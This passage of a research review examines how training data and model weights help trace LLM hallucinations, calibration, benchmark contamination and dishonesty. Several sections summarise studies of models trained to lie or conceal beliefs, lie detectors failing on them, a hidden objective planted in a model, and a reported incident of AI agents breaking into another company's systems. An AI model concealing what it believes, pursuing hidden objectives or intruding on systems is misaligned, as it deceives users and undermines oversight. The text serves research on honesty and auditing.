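A model that rejects everything has $r = 0$ and $s = 1$, so it scores $1-a$. For the 7B model, that is 24.5% on academic papers and 67.1% on the filtered current events, close to the actual 28.0% and 66.3%. Whatever the value of $s$, a score of 28.0% means that the model rejected between 63% and 95% of its correct answers on academic papers. This looks like underconfidence, although Ye and colleagues call it overconfidence. It could also be a bias toward the letter B, because the prompt always offered "correct" as A and "incorrect" as B. Swapping the letters would test that.

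The largest model has the reverse problem. Its answers were right 83.0% of the time on academic papers and 80.2% on web text, so approving every answer would have earned those same scores. Its self-checks scored 83.8% and 79.7%. For frequent and rare entities, its answers were right 92.2% and 68.2% of the time, and its self-checks scored 92.3% and 67.0%. The model may still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since different mixes of $r$ and $s$ give the same total, but these scores are not evidence that it does. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

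### What the filter removed

The main results on later events come from a filtered set of questions. Ye and colleagues worried that models might answer some questions from older knowledge, so they rewrote each question without answer options and asked each of the three models 11 times. They kept a question only if all 33 answers were wrong.

A model that picks the correct option on a question it has failed 11 times without options has probably guessed or ruled out the others. A lucky guess gives it little basis for approving that answer and rejecting another, so a poor self-checking score on such questions is almost inevitable.

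On the unfiltered questions, the largest model's self-checks were right 64% to 67% of the time. That beats giving the same verdict every time, by 9 points on RealTime QA and 4 on current events. The model did less well against that baseline on the corpus questions. So the collapse at the edge of the training data comes mostly from the filter and from uneven numbers of right and wrong answers. Removing questions that models can answer should lower accuracy, yet the models did worse on unfiltered RealTime QA than on the filtered version, so the two versions may differ in some other way.

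Written reasoning did not help much. It left the largest model's self-checks on the unfiltered questions at about 64% and cut the 13B model's score on academic papers from 62.5% to 38.2%. On filtered RealTime QA, it raised the average probability the smallest model gave to the correct answer from 28% to 53%, while accuracy fell by two points. Ye and colleagues interpret this as inflated confidence, but the probability is for the correct answer, not the one the model chose, and it rose only from 8% to 14% on the unfiltered questions.

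Agreement among repeated answers may be a better signal than the model's verdict. The largest model's most common choice made up 97% of its answers on frequent entities, 82% on rare ones and 65% on unfiltered RealTime QA. A user can measure this agreement by asking the same question several times, without access to the corpus or the weights.

### Learned phrases of certainty

Unlike LUMOS, the study by Xia and colleagues, which combines word search with influence estimates, asks models to state their confidence as a number. Their method, TracVC, first has a model answer a question in as few words as possible, then asks for a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct.

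For each case it retrieves two sets of ten training examples. The content set shares words with the question and the answer. The confidence set shares words with the request for a probability and the figure that the model gave. One set for the Hodgkin question might hold pages about chemists and Oxford, and the other a statistics exercise and a forum post that ends "I'm 95% confident". TracVC then scores the influence of each example $d$ on the exchange $x$, which consists of the question, the answer, the request and the figure:

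$$\psi(d, x) = \frac{g(d) \cdot g(x)}{\lVert g(d)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}.$$

This is TracIn's gradient product with both gradients scaled to the same length, as in TrackStar. To save computation, $g$ covers only the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each token.

Each question gives 100 pairs of one content example and one confidence example. The reported ratio counts which of the two has more influence, over all pairs and questions:

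$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content example has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence example has more influence}}.$$

Across 4,817 questions from five public datasets, the content example came out ahead in 44% of pairs for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (a ratio of 0.78), 59% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (1.42) and 54% for the first OLMo (1.16).

A ratio below 1 suggests that texts about being confident influenced the 13B model's stated confidence more than texts about the subject did. A model trained on many sentences like "I am 95% confident" can produce a plausible number after any answer, true or false. If the number were instead based on pages about Hodgkin, it could at least vary with how much text about her the model was trained on.

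The evidence for this reading is weak in places. When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence number out of the exchange, the ratios hardly changed (0.75 and 1.41 for the two OLMo 2 models). They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could equally mean that the score reflects the wording of the request and depends little on the number. A text has gradients only for the embeddings of its own tokens, so texts that share words with the request, which is the same in every exchange, probably score higher. That would favour the confidence set in all models, though it wouldn't explain why the two OLMo 2 models differ.

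The direction of the result also depends on how one combines the scores. For the 13B model, the content examples had the higher average influence, even though they scored lower in most pairs. The ratio also does not measure calibration, and it had no significant correlation with accuracy across the question sets. It was higher for correctly answered questions in the 13B model, but not in the smaller OLMo models.

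### The wrong index for OLMo 2

Xia and colleagues searched for pretraining text in an existing public index of Dolma 1.7, which they list as OLMo 2's pretraining data. Two other papers identify a different corpus, OLMo-Mix-1124. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links to this mix of about 4 trillion tokens, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes the main pretraining of the 7B model as one pass through it.

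Dolma 1.7 is therefore a proxy for OLMo 2's training data. The two share at least the part from which LUMOS takes its Wikipedia questions. But OLMo 2 may never have trained on some of the retrieved pages, and the gradient comparison would still give them influence scores, because it can score any text. The search also could not return pages that are only in OLMo 2's data.

The ratios for post-training data do not have this problem, because Xia and colleagues built their own index of the actual datasets. These ratios were 0.80 for the 13B model and 1.72 for the 7B model. The two models therefore still differ, but two models are too few to attribute the difference to size, and they were also trained on different preference data.

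### Following confidence through training

Ai2 publishes checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so researchers can check when a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy. Xia and colleagues used these checkpoints and the post-training data to track their ratio. Preference training or reinforcement learning raised the ratio in the first OLMo and in Tülu 3, but not in either OLMo 2 model. These stages generally did not move it across 1, and Xia and colleagues suspect that pretraining determines whether a model's ratio is above or below 1.

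*Represented but misread* (2026) uses the same kind of checkpoints to study how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally. It follows OLMo 2 7B from the base model through imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. It also covers three branches from the Olmo 3 7B base model, one for reasoning, one for conversation and one for reinforcement learning without a prior imitation stage. These branches would also suit a study of calibration, because any difference between them must have arisen after pretraining.

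Such a study would sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $b$. Suppose that a checkpoint states 0.9 for 600 answers, of which 420 are right, and 0.6 for 400 answers, of which 240 are right. The first group is 20 points too confident and the second is exactly right, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. If the same calculation gave 0.03 one stage earlier, expressions of certainty in the data of the stage in between would be the first suspects. Computing the error for token probabilities as well would show whether the model itself had become overconfident or only its wording.

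### Do corpus counts add anything?

Counts of how often wording occurs in the training text seem to add a little to a model's own probabilities when predicting which answers are wrong, and they may matter most for names that rarely appear in that text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama's own 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. They counted how often short sequences from each question and answer occur in 1.3 trillion tokens of the training text, then tried to predict which answers were wrong.

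The counts alone were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. Such predictors are usually scored by the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, where pure guessing scores 0.5. Counts for the question's wording scored about 0.6 on trivia-style questions and had no predictive value on CoQA, where the answer is in a supplied passage. The average log-probability of the answer did better on all three question sets. Very frequent answers were often wrong, perhaps because they were stock phrases.

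Next they trained small decision trees, with and without the counts, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the 7B model's results for trees that make three successive splits.

| Question set | One cut-off on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree with raw counts added | Tree with sequence scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
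| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

The sequence scores, which measure how often a token follows the ones before it in the corpus, added nothing here. Raw counts added one or two points on two of the sets and 14 on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain calls for caution because it falls to 8 or 9 points when compared with a single cut-off, and the accuracies are consistent with a test of only 33 questions in each of five runs. The trees given the counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain.

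On NQ-Open, one branch of the count-based tree isolated 57 wrong answers. The examples Zhang and colleagues print from that branch consist only of "Q:", the label that introduces a question in the prompt. The model had copied the format instead of answering. A filter for that string would catch these cases without a trillion-token index, but it would not detect factual errors such as a false birthplace.

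Counting names works better than counting phrases, at least for deciding when a model should look something up. QuCo-RAG, a system by Min and colleagues, searches Wikipedia before answering if the names in the question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average in OLMo 2's corpus. After the model writes each sentence, QuCo-RAG also checks the pairs of names that the sentence connects. If a pair never occurs within the same 1,000 tokens of the corpus, it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

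With this system, the 13B OLMo 2 gave exactly the right answer to 41.7% of questions that require several facts, such as who the mother of a film's director is, compared with 29.7% for the best alternative. Most of the alternatives use the model's own probabilities or internal activity to decide when to search. In one example, the model invented a director for the film *Polish-Russian War*, and a method based on its probabilities rated the name as low in uncertainty. For the rarest names, two such methods were barely more accurate than no search, while counts raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The gap was smaller for moderately common names.

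These scores measure final answers, though, and the systems differ in what they search for as well as when. QuCo-RAG leaves the suspect name out of its query, while at least two of its rivals searched for the invented director and found nothing useful. Giving every system the same queries would separate the value of the counts from the value of better queries. Min and colleagues also compared the counts with the model's signals but did not combine them, so their results do not show how much either adds to the other.

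In LUMOS, the smallest model gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% for frequent entities and 42% for rare ones. Its probabilities already carried some information about frequency, which is a reason to expect overlap with training-data counts. Counts can help only where the probabilities fail to reflect how little relevant text the training data contained.

They also miss errors like the one in the Hodgkin example. "Dorothy Hodgkin was born in Oxford" would pass QuCo-RAG's check because her name and the city's occur together on many pages about her career. A detector that checked whether those pages give Oxford as her birthplace would catch the error, but it would have to analyze their text.

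## Which honesty questions need the training data, and which need only the weights?

Researchers can check whether an answer is false, and test whether a model represents the truth, without seeing its training data. They need the data to find out where the answer came from. Whether a false answer is dishonest depends by definition only on what the model represents, but current methods measure that so unreliably that it often helps to know what the model was trained on.

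### What the weights can show

The case for working from weights alone is strong. Anyone who can run a model can study both its answers and its internal representations. Without the training data, a researcher can still train a probe on the model's activations, alter those activations to see whether the answers change, or compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Llama and Qwen also have far more users than Olmo or Pythia, and their largest models are more capable, so results about them apply directly to systems that people rely on.

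Steering is one such use. The researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with honest answers, then shifts the activity in that direction while the model writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this on Qwen3.6-27B with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Steering raised the honesty score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, depending on the method, and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern.

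Lie detection can also be studied without the training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies in the replies of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including a Llama and a Qwen. The networks first received only the text of each reply, then the word probabilities as well, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output made the crucial difference, and adding layers further from it helped little. More access did not always improve detection of kinds of lies that the networks had not trained on.

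### The access each question needs

| Question | Access needed | What a researcher can learn with less |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer false? | The answer and a reliable reference | Little, without a reference |
| Is the model calibrated? | Repeated answers, or the weights for exact token probabilities | Stated confidence, from a single answer |
| Does the model represent the truth? | The weights | Whether it gives the right answer in some other wording |
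| Was it ever exposed to the truth? | The training data from every stage | That exposure is unlikely, if the event came after training ended |
| Did it copy a falsehood? | The training data, and checkpoints or retraining to show cause | That it can recite certain passages word for word |
| Is a correct answer recall or generalization? | The training data | Whether it also solves new problems of the same kind |
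| Which stage introduced the error? | Checkpoints from between the stages, then that stage's data to find the cause | Whether the base model already made the error, if the developer released one |
| Is the error dishonest? | The weights, and often the training data | Whether the model contradicts itself under pressure |

Researchers can test one form of calibration using only a model's answers, although calibration is part of the case for needing the weights. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 20 times and 14 of the answers mean "Cairo", however they are worded. The model's confidence in Cairo is then 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that, when confidence is measured this way, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families are nearly always well calibrated if they answer without step-by-step reasoning, even models with under a billion parameters.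 *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) applies the same idea to five commercial models, using only their answers.

The question about stages is unusual because the first half can be answered with checkpoints, but the second half requires the training data. Meta released both the base model and the assistant for Llama 3.1, so anyone can check whether an error began before or after post-training. Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B, so even that comparison is impossible.

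### When is a false answer dishonest?

Finding the right answer in the corpus does not prove that the model knows it. Hron and colleagues' best models still got about 5% of their own training facts wrong, and under strict privacy settings GPT-2 failed to learn facts it had trained on 900 times.

Exposure to a falsehood in training is no better as evidence that a model believes it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. If a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green, the developer knows exactly what the training text contained, but not whether the model now believes the sentence or produces it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something. They found only limited evidence that most of these models held the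 beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Researchers trained 13 models from two Qwen models and looked for signs of belief outside the training examples. One model had learned that its user is a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "allée", citing the user's sex in its written reasoning. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. Its behaviour on the translation is better evidence of belief than the training text is.

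Measurements of a model's internal activity don't show how the model came to represent something. In the OLMo 2 tests by Ye and colleagues, a classifier trained on internal activity beat the models' own answers by similar margins on rare facts from the corpus and on events after training. A high score from such a classifier therefore can't show that a fact was in the training data. It also doesn't show that the model uses what the classifier found. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steers seven models along directions that reveal their hallucinations, and this generally fails to correct false answers.

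How a model learned to make a false statement also affects whether a lie detector will work. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use internal activity or token probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but partly because the study used models whose reasoning reveals the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Someone with only a finished assistant's weights doesn't know whether post-training taught it to make a particular false statement, so they can't tell which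 scores apply.

Training data can help here by changing how much a probe's result is worth. Suppose a model answers Oxford when asked for Dorothy Hodgkin's birthplace, while a probe marks Cairo as true. Let $K$ mean that the model really does represent Cairo as her birthplace. Then

$$P(K \mid \text{probe marks Cairo}) = \frac{P(K)\,r}{P(K)\,r + (1 - P(K))\,f},$$

where $r$ is how often the probe marks Cairo when the model represents it and $f$ is how often it does so when the model does not. Take $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, both invented. If hundreds of training documents give Cairo, a researcher might start with $P(K) = 0.9$, and the probe raises this to 0.96. If no document gives it, the starting value might be 0.1, and the same result from the probe raises it only to 0.23. The first case is reasonable evidence of a dishonest answer. The second is more likely a false alarm from the probe.

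### The dispute over Qwen 2.5

A long argument about Qwen 2.5 shows how hard it is to separate recall from generalization without the training data. In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), OLMo 2 and Llama 3 gained less from such rewards. One explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the benchmark questions and reinforcement learning merely helped it retrieve the answers. The other is that Qwen was already good at mathematics and almost any training brought this out.

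*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each question and comparing each model's continuation with the rest of the question. The table shows how often the two matched exactly.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
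| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models could supply the missing half of a question for older competition problems, but not for problems published after the models' release. Mathematical skill doesn't enable a model to guess a question's wording, so text from the older problems was almost certainly in the training data. The low score on Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, suggests that a benchmark's age alone doesn't determine whether a model can complete its questions.

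It is harder to show that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that mathematical ability does not explain the gains from random rewards. But their problems were long chains of arithmetic, and Qwen could be better at competition problems like those in MATH-500. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a fairer test.

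The prompt format also affects the results. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 disappeared when Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original running without its chat template, the fixed wording that normally surrounds a user's question. The original model did far worse with the template, and training largely made up that loss. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also stresses how much Qwen's scores depend on the prompt, and notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledged possible contamination because the training and test problems in MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500, are so similar. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts contamination as a concern but argues that a model can be good at a task without it, citing two sets of problems that the tested models often solved with no sign of a leak.

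Working from the weights, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training Qwen 2.5 with meaningless rewards made the answer tokens more predictable to the model but made it worse at modeling the question's wording. They traced the effect to layers 18 to 20, which appear to trigger the retrieval of a memorized solution, and to later layers that adapt to the shortcut. This supports the contamination explanation, but nobody outside Alibaba can check whether those solutions were in the training text, how many copies there were, or whether removing them would stop the effect.

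Olmo 3 allows such a check. Ettinger and colleagues trained its base model with random rewards and no benchmark score improved, which they take as a sign that they had removed the test questions successfully. On its own this is indirect evidence, like the evidence about Qwen. But anyone can also search Olmo 3's training data for the questions, including reworded versions that an exact search would miss. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) does this by turning passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It covers all of the post-training data for one Olmo 3 assistant but only 1% of the pretraining and mid-training text. If $k$ reworded copies of a question are scattered through the corpus, a random 1% sample contains at least one with probability

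$$1 - 0.99^k,$$

which is 1% for a single copy and 63% for a hundred. The search can estimate how common such copies are overall but usually can't settle whether a particular question had one.

### Substitutes for the missing data

The recitation test used on Qwen needs only the weights, or even just the model's answers, and it can prove that a text was in the training data. Failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Llama's 3.8% does not rule out training on MATH-500, since models do not retain most text that appears only once or twice in training. Other substitutes for the training data also recover some of the information it would provide.

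A proxy corpus can show roughly how common a name is. Counts in public corpora agree closely with one another, and Dolma counts predicted which way round Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 would recognise a fact. But a proxy is nearly useless for single rare facts. Suppose a fact appears once per trillion tokens of web text. C4 has 160 billion tokens, so the expected number of mentions is 0.16 and the chance of finding none is $e^{-0.16}$, or 85%. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, would have about 15 mentions. When HALoGEN searched C4 for the sources of Llama's errors, finding nothing was therefore only weak evidence that a source was missing from Llama's training data. A public corpus also can't show what is in a company's private post-training data.

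Wikipedia page views are even easier to obtain, and they correlate with how often a name occurs in Olmo 3's data. But page views are counted per person, while hallucinations concern particular facts about that person. Hodgkin's page has the same number of views whether the question is about her birthplace or her Nobel Prize. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that fame is a poor proxy for how frequent an association is.

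Questions about events after the training cutoff come closest to guaranteeing that a model had no exposure to the answers. The guarantee is imperfect because a model may infer an election result from older polls, or a company may update a model without announcing it. Filtering the questions, as Ye and colleagues did, reduces some of these problems but biases the remaining set. This method also cannot show that something was in the training data, so it cannot identify a falsehood copied from the data or a fact that was in the data but that the model fails to recall.

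A researcher can also expose a downloadable model to chosen facts by training it further. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* did this with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3, controlling exactly how many facts appeared once in the added training. The models' earlier training data remained unknown, and a material that entered the test database in 2025 may have appeared in a paper before the cutoff. Further training also differs from pretraining. Weights-only releases lack what Chang, Park and colleagues needed to resume OLMo's pretraining with invented facts, and fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones.

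### Membership inference

The most direct substitute for access to the training data is membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens to estimate whether the model trained on that text. Pythia is the standard model for testing these methods because its training data, the Pile, can be used to check the results. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random text from the training data as more likely to be in it than a random text from outside, so guessing gives 50%.

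In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models trained on the Pile, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues explain that the corpus is huge and the model passes over it only a few times, so one text leaves little trace. They add that a page outside the Pile may share most of its sentences with a page in it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

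A 2026 method does somewhat better. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, start from the problem that a model may find a text easy to predict simply because the text is simple. They correct for this with the score

$$S = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\left(\ell_j - \lambda h_j\right).$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the negative log of the probability the model gave token $j$, and $h_j$ is the entropy of its prediction at that point, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The set $F$ contains the positions where a token first occurs in the text, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A low $S$ suggests that the text was in the training data, because the model gave the actual tokens high probability even though its predictions had high entropy.

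On texts from the Pile, this method averages 60.0% across five Pythia sizes and seven kinds of text. With the 12-billion-parameter model, it scores 86.5% on computer code but only 59.0% on Wikipedia and 55.1% on general web pages, where most facts about people would be. With the same model, it scores 70.8% on another benchmark, WikiMIA, but that benchmark compares old Wikipedia pages with recent ones, so a detector can score well by identifying pages about recent events.

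If the method's threshold is set to flag 5% of texts from outside the corpus, it flags 16.4% of those inside. Suppose a researcher has found 1,000 web pages that give Hodgkin's birthplace as Oxford, and that 100 of them were in the training data. The method would flag about 16 of those 100 and miss the other 84. It would also flag about 45 of the 900 pages that were not in the training data, so nearly three in four flagged pages would be false alarms. The researcher also has to find the candidate pages before using the method, whereas a corpus search would find the pages itself.

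More computing power does not remove the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods, which compares the model under test with many others trained on similar text. On models with up to a billion parameters, its score stayed below 70% in practical settings. The method also needs text that resembles the original corpus, which is hard to collect when the corpus is secret.

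Heavy repetition is easier to detect. When Ke and colleagues repeatedly trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 56 short texts, their score completely separated these texts from 55 others after between eight and nine passes. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which both trained on the MATH training problems, to test a method for detecting leaked benchmark questions. The method detected the exposure in Olmo 3 with high confidence (0.992 on the accuracy-based measure), but in OLMo 2 its confidence was as low as 0.879 on one of its four measures. The test used only problems the models had trained on, so it could not measure false alarms. Such methods are therefore more useful for benchmarks, which appear many times on the web, than for a birthplace given on one page.

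### Search access without release

A developer could keep its corpus private and still let outsiders search it, but the search service would have to satisfy the developer's reasons for secrecy. According to Goyal and colleagues, AI companies resist giving auditors deeper access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private information. Both reasons apply at least as well to a corpus, which would show competitors how a company selects its data and may contain personal details from the web. Copyright is probably another reason. Benjamin Recht (2026) writes in *Public Intelligence* that lawsuits have revealed training on pirated libraries of books, and that the companies defend such training as fair use. Publishing the corpus would let authors look for their own work in it, and a company may find it harder to defend distributing copies of books than training on them.

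A search service that returned counts and short extracts would avoid most of this. Researchers could use it to see how often Cairo and Oxford occur near Hodgkin's name, and whether a false sentence was in the data. They could not use it to estimate influence, which requires the full documents, or to retrain the model without a given document. Outsiders would also have to trust that the index was complete, though they could partly check this by searching for texts the model can recite. For example, Qwen 2.5 completes some MATH-500 questions from memory, so if Alibaba offered an index of its training data and a search for those questions found nothing, the index would be incomplete.

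The closest precedent was much more restrictive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact from their report anything not already public. A corpus search on those terms would answer a few questions about one incident. Measuring how frequency affects hallucination takes thousands of queries, and researchers will think of many of them only after seeing earlier results.

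Goyal and colleagues also mention an experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only API access didn't. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. A third team with only the weights would have helped show which mattered.

### Are traceable models too small to matter?

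Most of the tracing described so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while Alibaba's largest has 2.4 trillion. If errors in large models had different causes, we could learn little about them from Olmo.

Some findings seem to hold as models grow. The link between accuracy and the number of relevant documents appeared in every size of BLOOM, up to 176 billion parameters. The calibration that *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures in base models also hardly changes with size, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

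Other trends suggest that a growing share of errors comes from facts that models have stored but fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and tries to separate these failures from facts that a model never stored. The strongest models had stored over 95% of the facts. If such a model still got 20% of the questions wrong, at most a quarter of its errors could come from facts it had not stored. Counting the training documents that mention a fact would then explain fewer of the model's errors, and the rest would be better studied through its weights. However, Wikipedia facts are a favourable case because web corpora contain many copies of Wikipedia. A fact from a local newspaper is much more likely to be missing.

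Larger models may also suit weights-only methods better. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 downloadable models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This result covers only lies the models were prompted to tell.

The objection about size is also weaker since September 2026, when MBZUAI released K2-Horizon. Its largest version has nearly 12 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. The "A23B" in its full name indicates that it uses only about 23 billion of them per token, so it may behave more like a mid-sized model in some ways. It still lags behind commercial models in factual knowledge, but it is large enough to test whether the patterns found in Olmo hold in larger models. A researcher could count the documents behind a few thousand facts in its pretraining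 data, sort its errors into facts it never stored and facts it failed to recall, and see whether the first group shrinks as quickly as in the weights-only models.

### Text written by other models

Even with a complete corpus, researchers cannot always trace text back to a human source. In *Open and Shut*, Recht (2026) praises Olmo as an open-corpus model but points out how much its developers relied on models with undisclosed corpora. Llama supplied annotations for FineMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. Qwen generated some of the mathematical text for later training, and some of the reasoning examples came from GPT-4. Recht still counts FineMath as open because anyone can download it, but he asks whether a model that learns from the output of closed models is fully open.

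The three uses affect tracing differently. The FineMath pages are web text, so a researcher who finds a false sentence there has found its source, although Llama's annotations may explain why the page was in the corpus. A researcher can trace a false sentence that Qwen or GPT-4 wrote only as far as the document it appears in. If GPT-4 wrote an example that gives Hodgkin's birthplace as Oxford, and Olmo memorized and repeats it, the source of Olmo's error is known. But only OpenAI could investigate whether GPT-4 copied the error from a web page or made it up.

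Contamination could spread the same way. A Qwen model that had memorized benchmark problems might reproduce them, perhaps with new numbers or names, in the exercises it generates for another model. The developers of the second model could remove every exact copy of the benchmark and still train on its contents. A search by meaning might find the exercises, but only Alibaba could check whether they came from the benchmark.

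This limit matters more as developers, including K2-Horizon's, use more synthetic text. Developers could reduce the problem by labelling each synthetic document with the model and prompt that produced it. Researchers could then compare error rates in human and synthetic text about the same subjects, and retrain a small model without one generator's documents to see which false answers disappear.
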